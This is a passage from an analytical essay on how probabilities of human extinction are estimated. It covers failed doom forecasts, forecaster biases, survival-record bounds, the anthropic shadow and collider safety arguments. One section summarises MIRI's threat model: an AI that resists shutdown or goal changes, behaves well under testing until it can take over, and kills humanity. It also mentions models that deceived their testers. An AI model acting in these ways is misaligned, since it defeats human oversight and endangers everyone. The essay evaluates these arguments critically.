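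Most people who predicted the end of the world did not base their claims on science, but researchers can be overconfident too. In its discussion of false prophets, the Future of Humanity Institute suggests Ehrlich, who was a scientist, and the Club of Rome as possible examples. The Club of Rome, a group of businessmen and academics, sponsored *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book based on the World3 simulation. Its case is less clear than Ehrlich's because the book's main warning was about the following hundred years, a period that has not ended.

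Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted disaster, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university. Forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and later ones an average of 21.

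The 48 failed forecasts are much weaker evidence of excessive pessimism than 48 independent failures would be, because they all concerned the same climate and some came from people, including Ehrlich, who kept making new ones. If the forecasts had been independent and each had had a 10% chance of coming true, the chance that all would fail would have been 0.9^48, or about 0.6%. In that case, even a cautious estimate of 10% for each would have been too pessimistic.

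Rode and Fischbeck also point out that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure". If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to count it, so survivors will always find that such predictions have failed, however good the forecasters were. The same problem affects attempts to learn from humanity's long survival. This doesn't excuse Ehrlich, because a famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left billions of witnesses. His failure is real evidence against people who make predictions like his, but only indirect evidence against a forecast of extinction.

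Many past warnings were also about a risk, and a risk can be real even if the disaster never comes. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* describes a childhood of practising for nuclear war under a school desk, followed by warnings that climate change would wipe everyone out, and gives these as reasons to be a little sceptical about AI, though less than before. But if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a 55% chance of getting through sixty years without one, so the teachers who ran those drills may have been right about the danger.

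Other predictions were wrong mainly about the date. Fake Nous' *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, a blog post arguing against Yudkowsky's near-certainty, starts with the long history of exaggerated claims about AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did not beat the champion until 1997.

The false alarms are still a good reason to start with a low probability when someone predicts a new catastrophe. If that probability is 1%, evidence that is ten times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false raises it to about 9%. Ehrlich went wrong because he thought food production could not keep up with population. The argument about AI doesn't rely on that assumption, so refuting it requires finding a mistake in the argument itself.

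### Worried people in a worried field

People who study a danger professionally are rarely a random sample. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many AI researchers chose the field because they believed AI could change the world, and that people who believe this will reasonably think the change could be for the worse. They write that in the smaller AI safety community, a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment to the cause. They add that forecasters overlap heavily with the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk.

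Such selection can turn a minority view into a majority one. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who have each honestly estimated the risk from AI, 100 put it above 10%. If one in ten of those 100 goes to work on AI safety, and one in a hundred of the others does, the field gains ten people with estimates above 10% and nine without. A survey of the field would then find a majority above 10%, whether the true risk was large or tiny.

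The field would look much the same, though, if people joined it calm and became worried by what they learned there. Selection can also reduce the number of worried people. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) admits that he long avoided reading about the subject because he was afraid he might come to believe in something like a 30% risk and then feel obliged to act on it. If many clever people avoid the question for that reason, the low estimates they give when asked are not very informative either.

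Members of a group also influence one another's estimates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines a prominent thinker who has to put a figure on a new danger and guesses 5%. Other people remember the figure and stay close to it, newcomers see that all the experts say about 5%, and soon it is the moderate view. If the first person had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the published medians of the 2022 tournament to anchor estimates in future tournaments in the same way.

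Journalists and search engines then select among forecasts again. Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts of climate catastrophe were easier to find online if they mentioned no uncertainty. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts and other people in fewer than half, so the public was more likely to come across forecasts by people who knew less.

These are good reasons to expect some exaggeration, but the wide spread of answers to the December 2024 survey showed that AI researchers as a whole don't behave like people under strong pressure to agree. Group pressure more plausibly explains the agreement in narrow circles where nearly everyone gives a high figure.

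### Scoring rules that punish low forecasts

A more technical suspicion is about how forecasting websites grade their users. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a one in a million chance gets a penalty of 13.8, while someone who said 1% gets 4.6. If it doesn't happen, the person who said 1% gets a penalty of only 0.01. Anyone who said 0% and was wrong gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

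Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with only a vague range in mind should choose a figure near the top of it. They explain in a footnote that the logarithmic score, because it is a proper scoring rule, rewards people for reporting the average of the values they consider possible. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%. The middle value is 0.01%, but the average is 0.34%, about 34 times as high.

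This is less of a distortion than it seems, because Lewis's rule, described earlier, also tells people who are unsure about a chance to average the possible values. This forecaster should therefore believe 0.34%. Raising the estimate to 1% for safety would roughly triple it, but would increase the expected penalty only from 0.0225 to 0.0255. An increase that small does little to deter people who want to exaggerate, though it still gives them no incentive to do so.

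For extinction, scoring instead favours low forecasts, because nobody will be around to apply the infinite penalty. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore say 0%. Most of the figures that alarm the public come from interviews and social media, where nobody scores forecasts. Scoring incentives could inflate forecasts of disasters that leave survivors, but they are a poor explanation for Hubinger's 10% or Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

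### Biases in both directions

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006), who later became famous for predicting disaster, reviewed decades of psychological experiments on errors of judgement. The table gives his main examples and the direction in which each would probably push an estimate of extinction risk.

| Bias | What experimenters or researchers found | Probable effect |
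|---|---|---|
| Availability: judging by how easily examples come to mind | People on flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible | Down, because nobody remembers an extinction |
| Hindsight: finding past events more predictable than they were | 57% of people who knew that a flood had happened thought the city should have prepared for it, against 24% of those who didn't know | Down, because people underrate future surprises |
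| Conjunction fallacy: finding a detailed story more probable than a simple one | Analysts gave a Soviet invasion of Poland plus a diplomatic break with the USA a higher probability than others gave the break alone | Up for a vivid disaster story, down for a detailed reassurance |
| Underrating alternatives | People underestimate the chance that at least one of seven 10% events will happen, which is 52% | Down, because extinction has many possible causes |
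| Motivated scepticism | People look harder for flaws in arguments they dislike | Either |
| Anchoring: staying close to a number one has just seen | A wheel of fortune that stopped at 15 or 65 changed people's median guess about the United Nations from 25% to 45% | Either |
| Affect: judging by general liking | People who learn that a technology has large benefits also rate its risks as lower | Down for people who like AI, up for people who don't |
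| Overconfidence | People's "98% certain" ranges missed the right answer 43% of the time | Towards 0% or 100% |
| Scope neglect | People would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 | None on the estimate, but a weaker response |
| Bystander apathy | 75% of people who were alone reported smoke, but only 10% of those with two calm companions did | Down, if other people's calm seems reassuring |

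Several of these push estimates down, and Yudkowsky thought people tend to underestimate the risk of extinction because they have never seen it happen. Films may push estimates up. He complained that journalists mention the *Terminator* films as though the events in them had already happened.

titotal describes another error that pushes estimates up. Ask a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, and says 5%. The geological estimate is about one in 14,000, so this show of modesty has produced a figure roughly 700 times too high. A 5% or 10% chance of extinction from AI could come about in the same way, as a polite way of saying "I don't know".

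A follow-up to the 2022 tournament shows how much anchoring may matter. In one survey, 912 American college graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would die out by 2100. The researchers later asked members of the same sample to give the chance as "1 in X", after showing them examples of rare events such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. titotal thinks that percentages may draw people towards answers above 1%, while examples of freak accidents draw them towards tiny ones. At least one of the two medians must be wildly wrong, but the experiment can't show which.

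Yudkowsky warned his readers against using this research selectively. Anyone who dislikes an argument can find a bias that might explain it, so he wanted critics to find the factual errors first: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" It is fair to ask this of people who can follow the argument. But a voter or minister who cannot check it must rely on the expert's word, and so needs to know whether experts of this kind tend to exaggerate.

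### How much evidence an extreme probability needs

Suppose the record of false alarms persuades someone to give the next prediction of doom a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. To reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, they would need evidence about 1,900 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false (19 × 99 = 1,881). Eleven independent findings, each twice as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false, would be enough, since 2^11 is 2,048.

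The same arithmetic applies to very low estimates. A probability of one in 100,000 means odds of 1 to 99,999, so getting there from 1% takes evidence about 1,000 times as likely if the prediction is false as if it is true. The next table gives the factor needed from three starting points.

| Prior | To reach 95% | To reach 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,881 | 1,010 |
| 10% | 171 | 11,111 |
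| 50% | 19 | 99,999 |

Astronomers have evidence of this strength against a collision with a large asteroid. Nobody has comparable evidence for or against an existential catastrophe from AI, so LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% needs a defence as much as Yampolskiy's 99.9% does.

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that 1% is the wrong place to start, because predicting the effects of building a mind more capable than any human has little in common with predicting a famine. Someone who starts at 50% needs evidence that multiplies the odds by only 19 to reach 95%. But then the estimate depends mostly on the starting point, and there is no agreed reference class for choosing it.

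They can also reply that one good argument may be stronger evidence than eleven findings. A valid proof from true premises would justify certainty on its own. But bad arguments often convince people too. Suppose someone finds 90% of correct arguments about the distant future convincing, but also 30% of incorrect ones. This person is only three times as likely to be convinced by a correct argument as by an incorrect one, so their being convinced raises a probability of 1% to about 3%.

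People's strongest convictions are especially unreliable. In one experiment Yudkowsky describes, people had to say which of two causes of death was more common and give the odds they were right. Answers given odds of up to 3 to 1 were correct about as often as people expected. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 should have been correct 99% of the time but were correct only 73% of the time, and those given odds of a million to one or more were correct 90% of the time.

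Yudkowsky concluded that when an expert puts the odds against something at a million to one, without data or a tested model, the real odds are probably more like twenty to one. This counts against very confident pessimists as well as very confident optimists, and he gave himself as an example. He had once been 90% sure that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most probably around 2018. By 2006 he thought this "complete gibberish", and he was embarrassed more by having been so sure of the dates than by the dates themselves.

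### What an announced estimate is worth

Most people will never examine the arguments and know only that some experts have announced a high estimate. They can treat the announcement as evidence and ask how much more likely the experts would be to make it if the risk were high than if it were not.

Suppose a listener starts with a prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If a group of researchers would announce a high number equally often whether or not the risk was high, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 5%. If they would announce it three times as often when the risk is high as when it is not, the odds become 3 to 19, and the listener's estimate should rise to about 14%. A second group with the same ratio would raise it to about 32%, provided its members reached their view independently.

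Critics who prove that a group is biased can therefore lower the likelihood ratio to 1, which returns the listener to 5%. They cannot bring the listener down to 0.01% unless the group is more likely to announce a high number when the risk is low than when it is high, and there is no obvious reason why it should be.

The ratio is hard to estimate. Harford lists several reasons for making a forecast that have little to do with its truth, including attention and reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, used a method based on Newton's physics that didn't work very well, but he prospered by advertising his successes. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* calls the people who trade these percentages a "very, very strange niche community" and reports that many left-wing critics think the AI companies are just trying to scare everyone.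 If those critics are right, the ratio is close to 1.

A warning is better evidence if the speaker loses something by giving it. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, which he would have been less likely to do if he had found the evidence reassuring. Hubinger still works there, and it is hard to say whether his remark helped the company by making its products sound powerful or harmed it by inviting regulation.

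The same test applies to low estimates. If a company would call its product safe whether or not it was, the public learns nothing when it does. By contrast, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that forecasters as a group lean towards worry, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% carries more weight than the same figure from sceptics would.

According to Talking Points Memo, the AI critic Gary Marcus complains that most of the insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. An AI researcher may be qualified to judge whether people can control a machine, but not whether a machine could design a plague that reached everybody.

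Listeners also depend on whoever chose the quotation. *The Problem*, a statement by Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Hinton as calling 10% within twenty years a reasonable number, and also as saying in April 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50%. People who hear only the first figure will get a very different idea of what Hinton believes from people who hear only the second.

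### The case for near-certain extinction

MIRI's statement, whose authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively. This is more careful than Ehrlich's claim that no crash programme could help. MIRI's claim rests on four premises.

The argument begins with the claim that AI will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games, became better than every human player in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons, and a company can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the birth canal limits the size of a human brain. AI systems could also help design their successors.

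They then argue that such an AI would pursue goals persistently, without needing feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish has neither, but it keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does. An AI that could carry out long and difficult projects in the real world would have to deal with obstacles in the same way, including people who tried to switch it off or change its goal.

The third premise is that the AI would have the wrong goal. Like Carlsmith, MIRI points out that developers reward good behaviour but can't directly choose or inspect the goals that result. It compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but left them with a taste for sugar and fat that now leads them to eat junk food. Testing would not solve the problem, because an AI that wanted to take over would have good reason to behave well until it could. Developers would therefore have to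 get the goal right the first time they built an AI capable of taking over.

Finally, MIRI argues that an extremely capable AI with the wrong goal would kill everyone. It could use the matter and energy that people need to live, it might want to stop them from building a rival, and its industry could make the planet too hot for them to survive. MIRI doesn't claim to know which goal the AI would have, but compares the possible goals to lottery tickets, nearly all of which lose. It says that ignorance about the details doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one.

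The lottery comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that uncertainty means fifty-fifty. But developers try hard to select a good goal rather than picking one at random, so the comparison works only if training gives them very little control over the result. Most of the case therefore depends on the third premise, because if developers could reliably give an AI good goals, its persistence and power would be useful.

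For four premises to have a 90% chance of all being true, they must average about 97% each, assuming the earlier ones are true. A reader who finds every step convincing and gives each 85% arrives at 52%. Multiplying probabilities this way can mislead, as Yudkowsky himself has argued, but near-certainty still seems to leave almost no room for a mistake in any step.

Another problem is how MIRI treats tests. It says that good behaviour in a test reveals very little, since a dangerous AI and a safe one would both behave well. Yet it also cites experiments in which models deceived their testers as signs of what is coming. As the earlier example of such a test showed, if MIRI raises its estimate after a bad result, it must, to be consistent, lower it at least slightly after a good one.

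Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* in September 2026 that a "slightly weaker version" of his view (at least a 10% chance of extinction) had become mainstream among AI researchers. But the difference is large, because going from 10% to 90% takes evidence that is 81 times as likely if the claim is true as if it's false, and many of the researchers he mentions evidently don't think they have it.

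Gowers's account is useful because he did not enter the field out of worry. Climate change had always frightened him more. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety, asked him to advise a new institute, and Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He then read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day and found it better than he had expected. In January 2025 he had told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now regards this as the kind of first objection to which worried people have a standard answer, such as MIRI's Stockfish example. But he doesn't share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. He calls himself "far too uncertain" to persuade anybody of a particular position, and hopes only that readers will stop dismissing the danger for reasons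 that others answered long ago.

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects an earlier step in the argument. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes Pinker's complaint that people who predict doom treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extrapolate it from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

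Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will overtake humans. He says this is all he needs. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that machines can overtake people, but it doesn't show how much power they would gain by doing so, and MIRI's fourth premise is true only if they would gain a great deal.

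MIRI doesn't assume that an AI would know everything, and it grants part of Pinker's point about experiments. A civilisation that thought 10,000 times as fast as ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times as fast, just as a car that went a hundred times as fast would not make a shopping trip a hundred times as short. MIRI expects an AI to overcome this limit by planning as carefully as the designers of space probes, and by working with tiny machines or microbes that it could test quickly. Perhaps it could, but a reader who gives the fourth premise 70% instead of 97% because of Pinker's doubts about experiments, and accepts everything else, would arrive at about 65% instead of MIRI's 90%.

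## How much judgement record-based estimates contain

Scientists have to make choices that the data do not determine when they turn a list of craters or fossils into a probability of extinction. Critics of p(doom) often contrast it with the resulting estimates for asteroids and volcanoes, which they regard as objective. But if those choices can change the answer a lot, subjectivity is a weak reason to dismiss a figure, because the accepted figures are partly subjective too.

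### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Adding up the risks from asteroids, eruptions and exploding stars leaves out any natural danger that nobody has thought of. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoided this problem by ignoring causes and considering only how long humans have survived. The oldest clearly modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old, and no natural danger, known or unknown, has wiped humans out in that time.

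They set an upper limit on the yearly rate of extinction, μ, in the same way as the 3/T limit for eruptions, but with a 10% chance of lasting so long in place of 5%:

exp(−200,000μ) = 0.1, so μ = ln 10 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have modest confidence that the true rate is lower than this. For an upper limit they could be nearly certain of, they used the rate that would give a one in a million chance of surviving 200,000 years, about 1 in 14,000 a year. The table repeats both calculations for longer records.

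| Start of the record | Length | Yearly rate that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Yearly rate that gives a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans in Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| A similar but slightly more primitive fossil from Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
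| The first members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A lineage that faced an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year would have about a 10% chance of lasting two million years. Used as an upper limit, that risk is about 0.01% a century. The loosest limit in the table is 0.7%, some sixty times as high. The arithmetic is undisputed, but someone has to judge how unlikely survival must be before a level of risk is ruled out, and whether *Homo erectus* counts as humanity. The second judgement is the reference class problem again. Someone asking whether *Homo sapiens* will survive may doubt that the genus's two million years are relevant, since every other species in it has died out.

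Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against the fossils of other species. With a correction for gaps in the fossil record, half of all hominin species, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, lasted longer than about 970,000 years. Under the same model, that implies an extinction rate of 1 in 1.4 million a year. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1 in 560,000 a year, which is far below their most cautious limit but slightly above their tightest one.

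The limit depends on the choice of fossil and confidence level, but even the loosest limit rules out very high estimates, such as a 10% chance per century that natural hazards kill everyone. If the risk had always been that high, the chance of humanity surviving for 200,000 years would have been less than one in 10^90.

### Dangers that our ancestors did not face

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over human history. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, objects that modern civilisation is fragile in new ways, so even ancient hazards may now be more dangerous. For most of history a solar storm harmed nobody. The storm of 1859 disrupted telegraph systems, and a similar one today could damage power grids and satellites. A small asteroid that explodes in the air could be mistaken for a nuclear attack, and Baum counted seven impacts between 1990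 and 2018 that led to some kind of military reaction.

Baum also points out that Stone Age people had no civilisation to lose, so their survival is weak evidence about a permanent collapse that leaves many people alive. But modern humans are far more numerous and widespread than their ancestors, which should make extinction less likely. Baum doesn't estimate the net effect, so his objection widens the range of reasonable answers without showing that the natural risk is high. The limits calculated by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues imply that anyone who puts the risk of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest limit.

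The survival record is little help with new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and the same 10% criterion gives a limit of 2.8% a year on the risk of extinction from them. That allows a risk of up to 94% over a century, so it rules out almost nothing. Nobody has yet built a machine that could overpower humanity, so there is no record of surviving one and the formula gives no limit. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are therefore no evidence against Hubinger's 10%.

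Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but they had to go beyond the record to argue this. They used President Kennedy's subjective estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. They also assumed, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. A one in three chance of war then gives an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risk.

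### The anthropic shadow

Observers can examine the record only in worlds where they survived, so the past may look safer than it was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this observer selection effect and gave a simple model of it in *Anthropic Shadow*.

Suppose 1,000 planets like the Earth each have a 50% chance of one enormous eruption in a million years, and the intelligent species on each planet has a 10% chance of surviving such an eruption. About 500 planets escape it, and the species survives on about 50 of the other 500. So about 550 planets have inhabitants who can study their past, and only 50 of these populations, or 9%, will find an eruption. If they took 9% as the chance of an eruption, their estimate would be 5.5 times too low.

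The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. If 90% of populations survived it, the inhabitants would estimate its probability at 47%, close to the true 50%. If nobody could survive it, no population would find such a disaster in its past, however common it was, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history is no guide to how often such events happen.

The effect should be largest for disasters whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth, such as super-eruptions. It matters less for asteroids, which astronomers can count directly, and for exploding stars, which they can see in other galaxies. Even for super-eruptions, the effect may be small. Ćirković and colleagues suggested that the Toba eruption had cut the human population to about 1,000, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite later evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. If people usually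 survive such eruptions, the effect removes few of them from the record.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. In Thomas's view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence.

Suppose the inhabitants of the imaginary planets don't know whether their planet is dangerous, with the 50% chance of an eruption, or perfectly safe, and both are equally likely at the start. Of 1,000 dangerous planets, 550 still have inhabitants, and 500 of those populations find no eruption in their past. Among survivors, a clean record is only weak evidence of safety, because 91% of those on dangerous planets have one too, but survival is also evidence of safety, because 450 of the dangerous planets have nobody left. In total,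 500 dangerous planets and 1,000 safe ones have populations with clean records, so a population with a clean record should put the chance that its planet is dangerous at one third. These counts would be the same if the eruptions were harmless, so a clean record is equally good evidence against deadly eruptions and harmless ones.

That calculation treats a population's own survival as something that might not have happened. Suppose instead that the universe contains a huge number of planets, and that either all of them are dangerous or all of them are safe. Somebody then survives either way. If people reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone alive after the eruptions could have happened, they will put the chance of a dangerous universe at 48%. If they also count an equally large population that lived on every planet beforehand, they will put it at 39%. The essay *Against Anthropic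 Shadow* (2022) criticises the idea on these grounds, arguing that the shadow appears only with a very specific choice of which observers to count. Bostrom had himself argued that conclusions of this kind deserve respect only if they are fairly robust to that choice, and had rejected the doomsday argument because it is not robust in this way.

Thomas's argument seems stronger, at least for one planet with an unknown level of danger. But researchers still disagree about how to reason from their own existence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes another rule, for estimating how common life is in the universe. In one of its examples, the choice of prior determines whether anything can be learned from the date at which humans are alive.

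The dispute matters little for the survival limits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested what would happen if early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before anyone could study fossils. If that step was equally likely to happen at any time, the bias raises their limits by less than a factor of two, even if the step normally takes billions of years. This is because where extinction is frequent, the few populations that reach science in time must have reached it unusually fast, so they would look back on a short history rather than one of 200,000 years.

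The bias is severe only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. Every scientist would then find a long record, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible because the timing of earlier advances seems to have varied a lot. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Their judgement about prehistory is reasonable, but the record cannot confirm it directly.

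### Planets that formed late

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to avoid the same bias in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, five years before *Anthropic Shadow*. They considered disasters that would destroy or sterilise the whole Earth. They argued that the planet's survival for more than four billion years doesn't prove that such disasters are rare, because nobody could find themselves on a planet that had suffered one.

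Their simplest remedy was to look at objects whose destruction people would have survived. One feared disaster involves a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would turn everything it touched into more of itself. If strangelets often destroyed planets, some of the Earth's neighbours should be gone by now, but all the planets from Mercury to Neptune are intact after 4.6 billion years. Astronomers can also see many stars more than ten billion years old.

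This doesn't work for vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop into a more stable state and destroy everything inside a bubble that grew at the speed of light. Nobody could see distant objects vanish, because the bubble would arrive at the same time as the light showing their destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

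Suppose that half of all habitable planets formed five billion years after the Big Bang and half formed nine billion years after it, and that vacuum decay destroys a given region once in a billion years on average. A late planet can form only if its region lasts four billion years longer than an early planet's, and the chance of that is exp(−4), or 1.8%. Only about one observer in 56 would then live on a late planet. Using a more realistic estimate of when planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom found that if disasters struck more often than once in 1.1 billion years, an observer would have less than a 0.1% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as the Earth.

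In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the theoretical physicist Adrian Kent called this a fundamental error. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. For disasters of that kind, a planet's chance of reaching a given age is the same whenever it formed, so we can't infer how common they are from the Earth's late formation. Kent is right about asteroids and most of the other dangers that Tegmark and Bostrom discussed. But his objection does not apply to vacuum decay, the danger for which they most needed the argument, because vacuum decay would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets.

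### When the argument itself may be wrong

Physicists cared about these disasters because some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might cause one. RHIC smashed atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. The standard reply was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. In a post on his blog, *Thinking long-term, vast and slow*, Sandberg explains that the reply has to mention the Moon because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The Moon's survival is not evidence against vacuum decay, however, because vacuum decay would have destroyed the Earth too.

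In an influential study, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz put the chance that RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet at less than two in a billion per year. They estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays should have produced in space and how many of those would have ended up in newly forming stars, then used the rate of supernovae to limit how many could be dangerous.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, object that a figure like this is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

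P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 0.1% chance of disaster. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The reader's estimate should therefore be about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

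A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals. Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

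The RHIC study reached its conclusion in about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the study reported. Kent found that different versions of the study misstated the probabilities. The safety case also did not account for the observer selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out this omission after the collider had been running for five years.

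Their own replacement figure had a similar weakness. They combined their limit of one natural disaster in a billion years with an earlier finding that nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, and concluded that the accelerator risk was below one in a trillion a year. Kent replied that the factor was only ten under the earlier work's most cautious assumptions. If those assumptions have even a 10% chance of being right, the limit rises about elevenfold. He also disputed that one in a trillion was "reassuringly small" when the possible loss included all future generations, but that is a disagreement about values.

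Some physicists have given far lower figures. Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the argument is wrong could easily outweigh it.

However, the formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what this is for a collider. A mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, and a reader who thought strangelets absurd could put this chance at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, which would keep the total at about one in a billion. So the final answer depends on a subjective probability of much the same kind as p(doom), even though the report contains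 only physics.

More evidence can reduce this dependence. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, RHIC's more powerful successor near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped charged ones produced by cosmic rays and survived. If they were stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three failed would be one in a billion. The flaws may not be independent, though, because the arguments share some physics.

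The asteroid estimate is even more robust, because the record limits how much a mistake could change it. If the orbit calculations behind Ord's estimate of one in 120,000 were worthless, the risk of a large impact would return to the average for a century, about one in 5,000. A 0.1% chance of such a failure therefore adds only one in five million to the risk.

The formula also applies to very high estimates, which it lowers to allow for a possible flaw in the argument. Someone who thinks MIRI's argument for 90% has an even chance of being sound, and who would otherwise put the risk at 10%, should estimate 50%. A small chance of error makes almost no difference to an estimate that is already moderate.

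### One model and two distant answers

Even two teams who agree on a model can end up far apart, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did from Fouchier over the experiments on influenza viruses. Their calculation had this structure:

P(pandemic) = P(laboratory infection) × P(safeguards fail to contain it, given an infection)

Because the model multiplies its inputs, disagreements about them multiply too. For two inputs to produce results ten million times apart, the two sides would have to differ by a factor of about 3,200 on each, or by more on one and less on the other. An analyst has to make two judgements that the data don't determine: which past accidents are comparable (for instance, those in all laboratories or only those in the most secure ones), and how far modern safeguards have changed the odds.

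Beard and colleagues conclude that a clear method need not be objective. They mention Martin Hellman, who drew on historical events to estimate the risk of nuclear war, multiplying the probabilities of four events in a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He openly selected his evidence so as not to seem alarmist. Estimates for great solar storms use real, dated events, but they also vary so much that one researcher, Love, could say only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

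### How far the data narrow the answer

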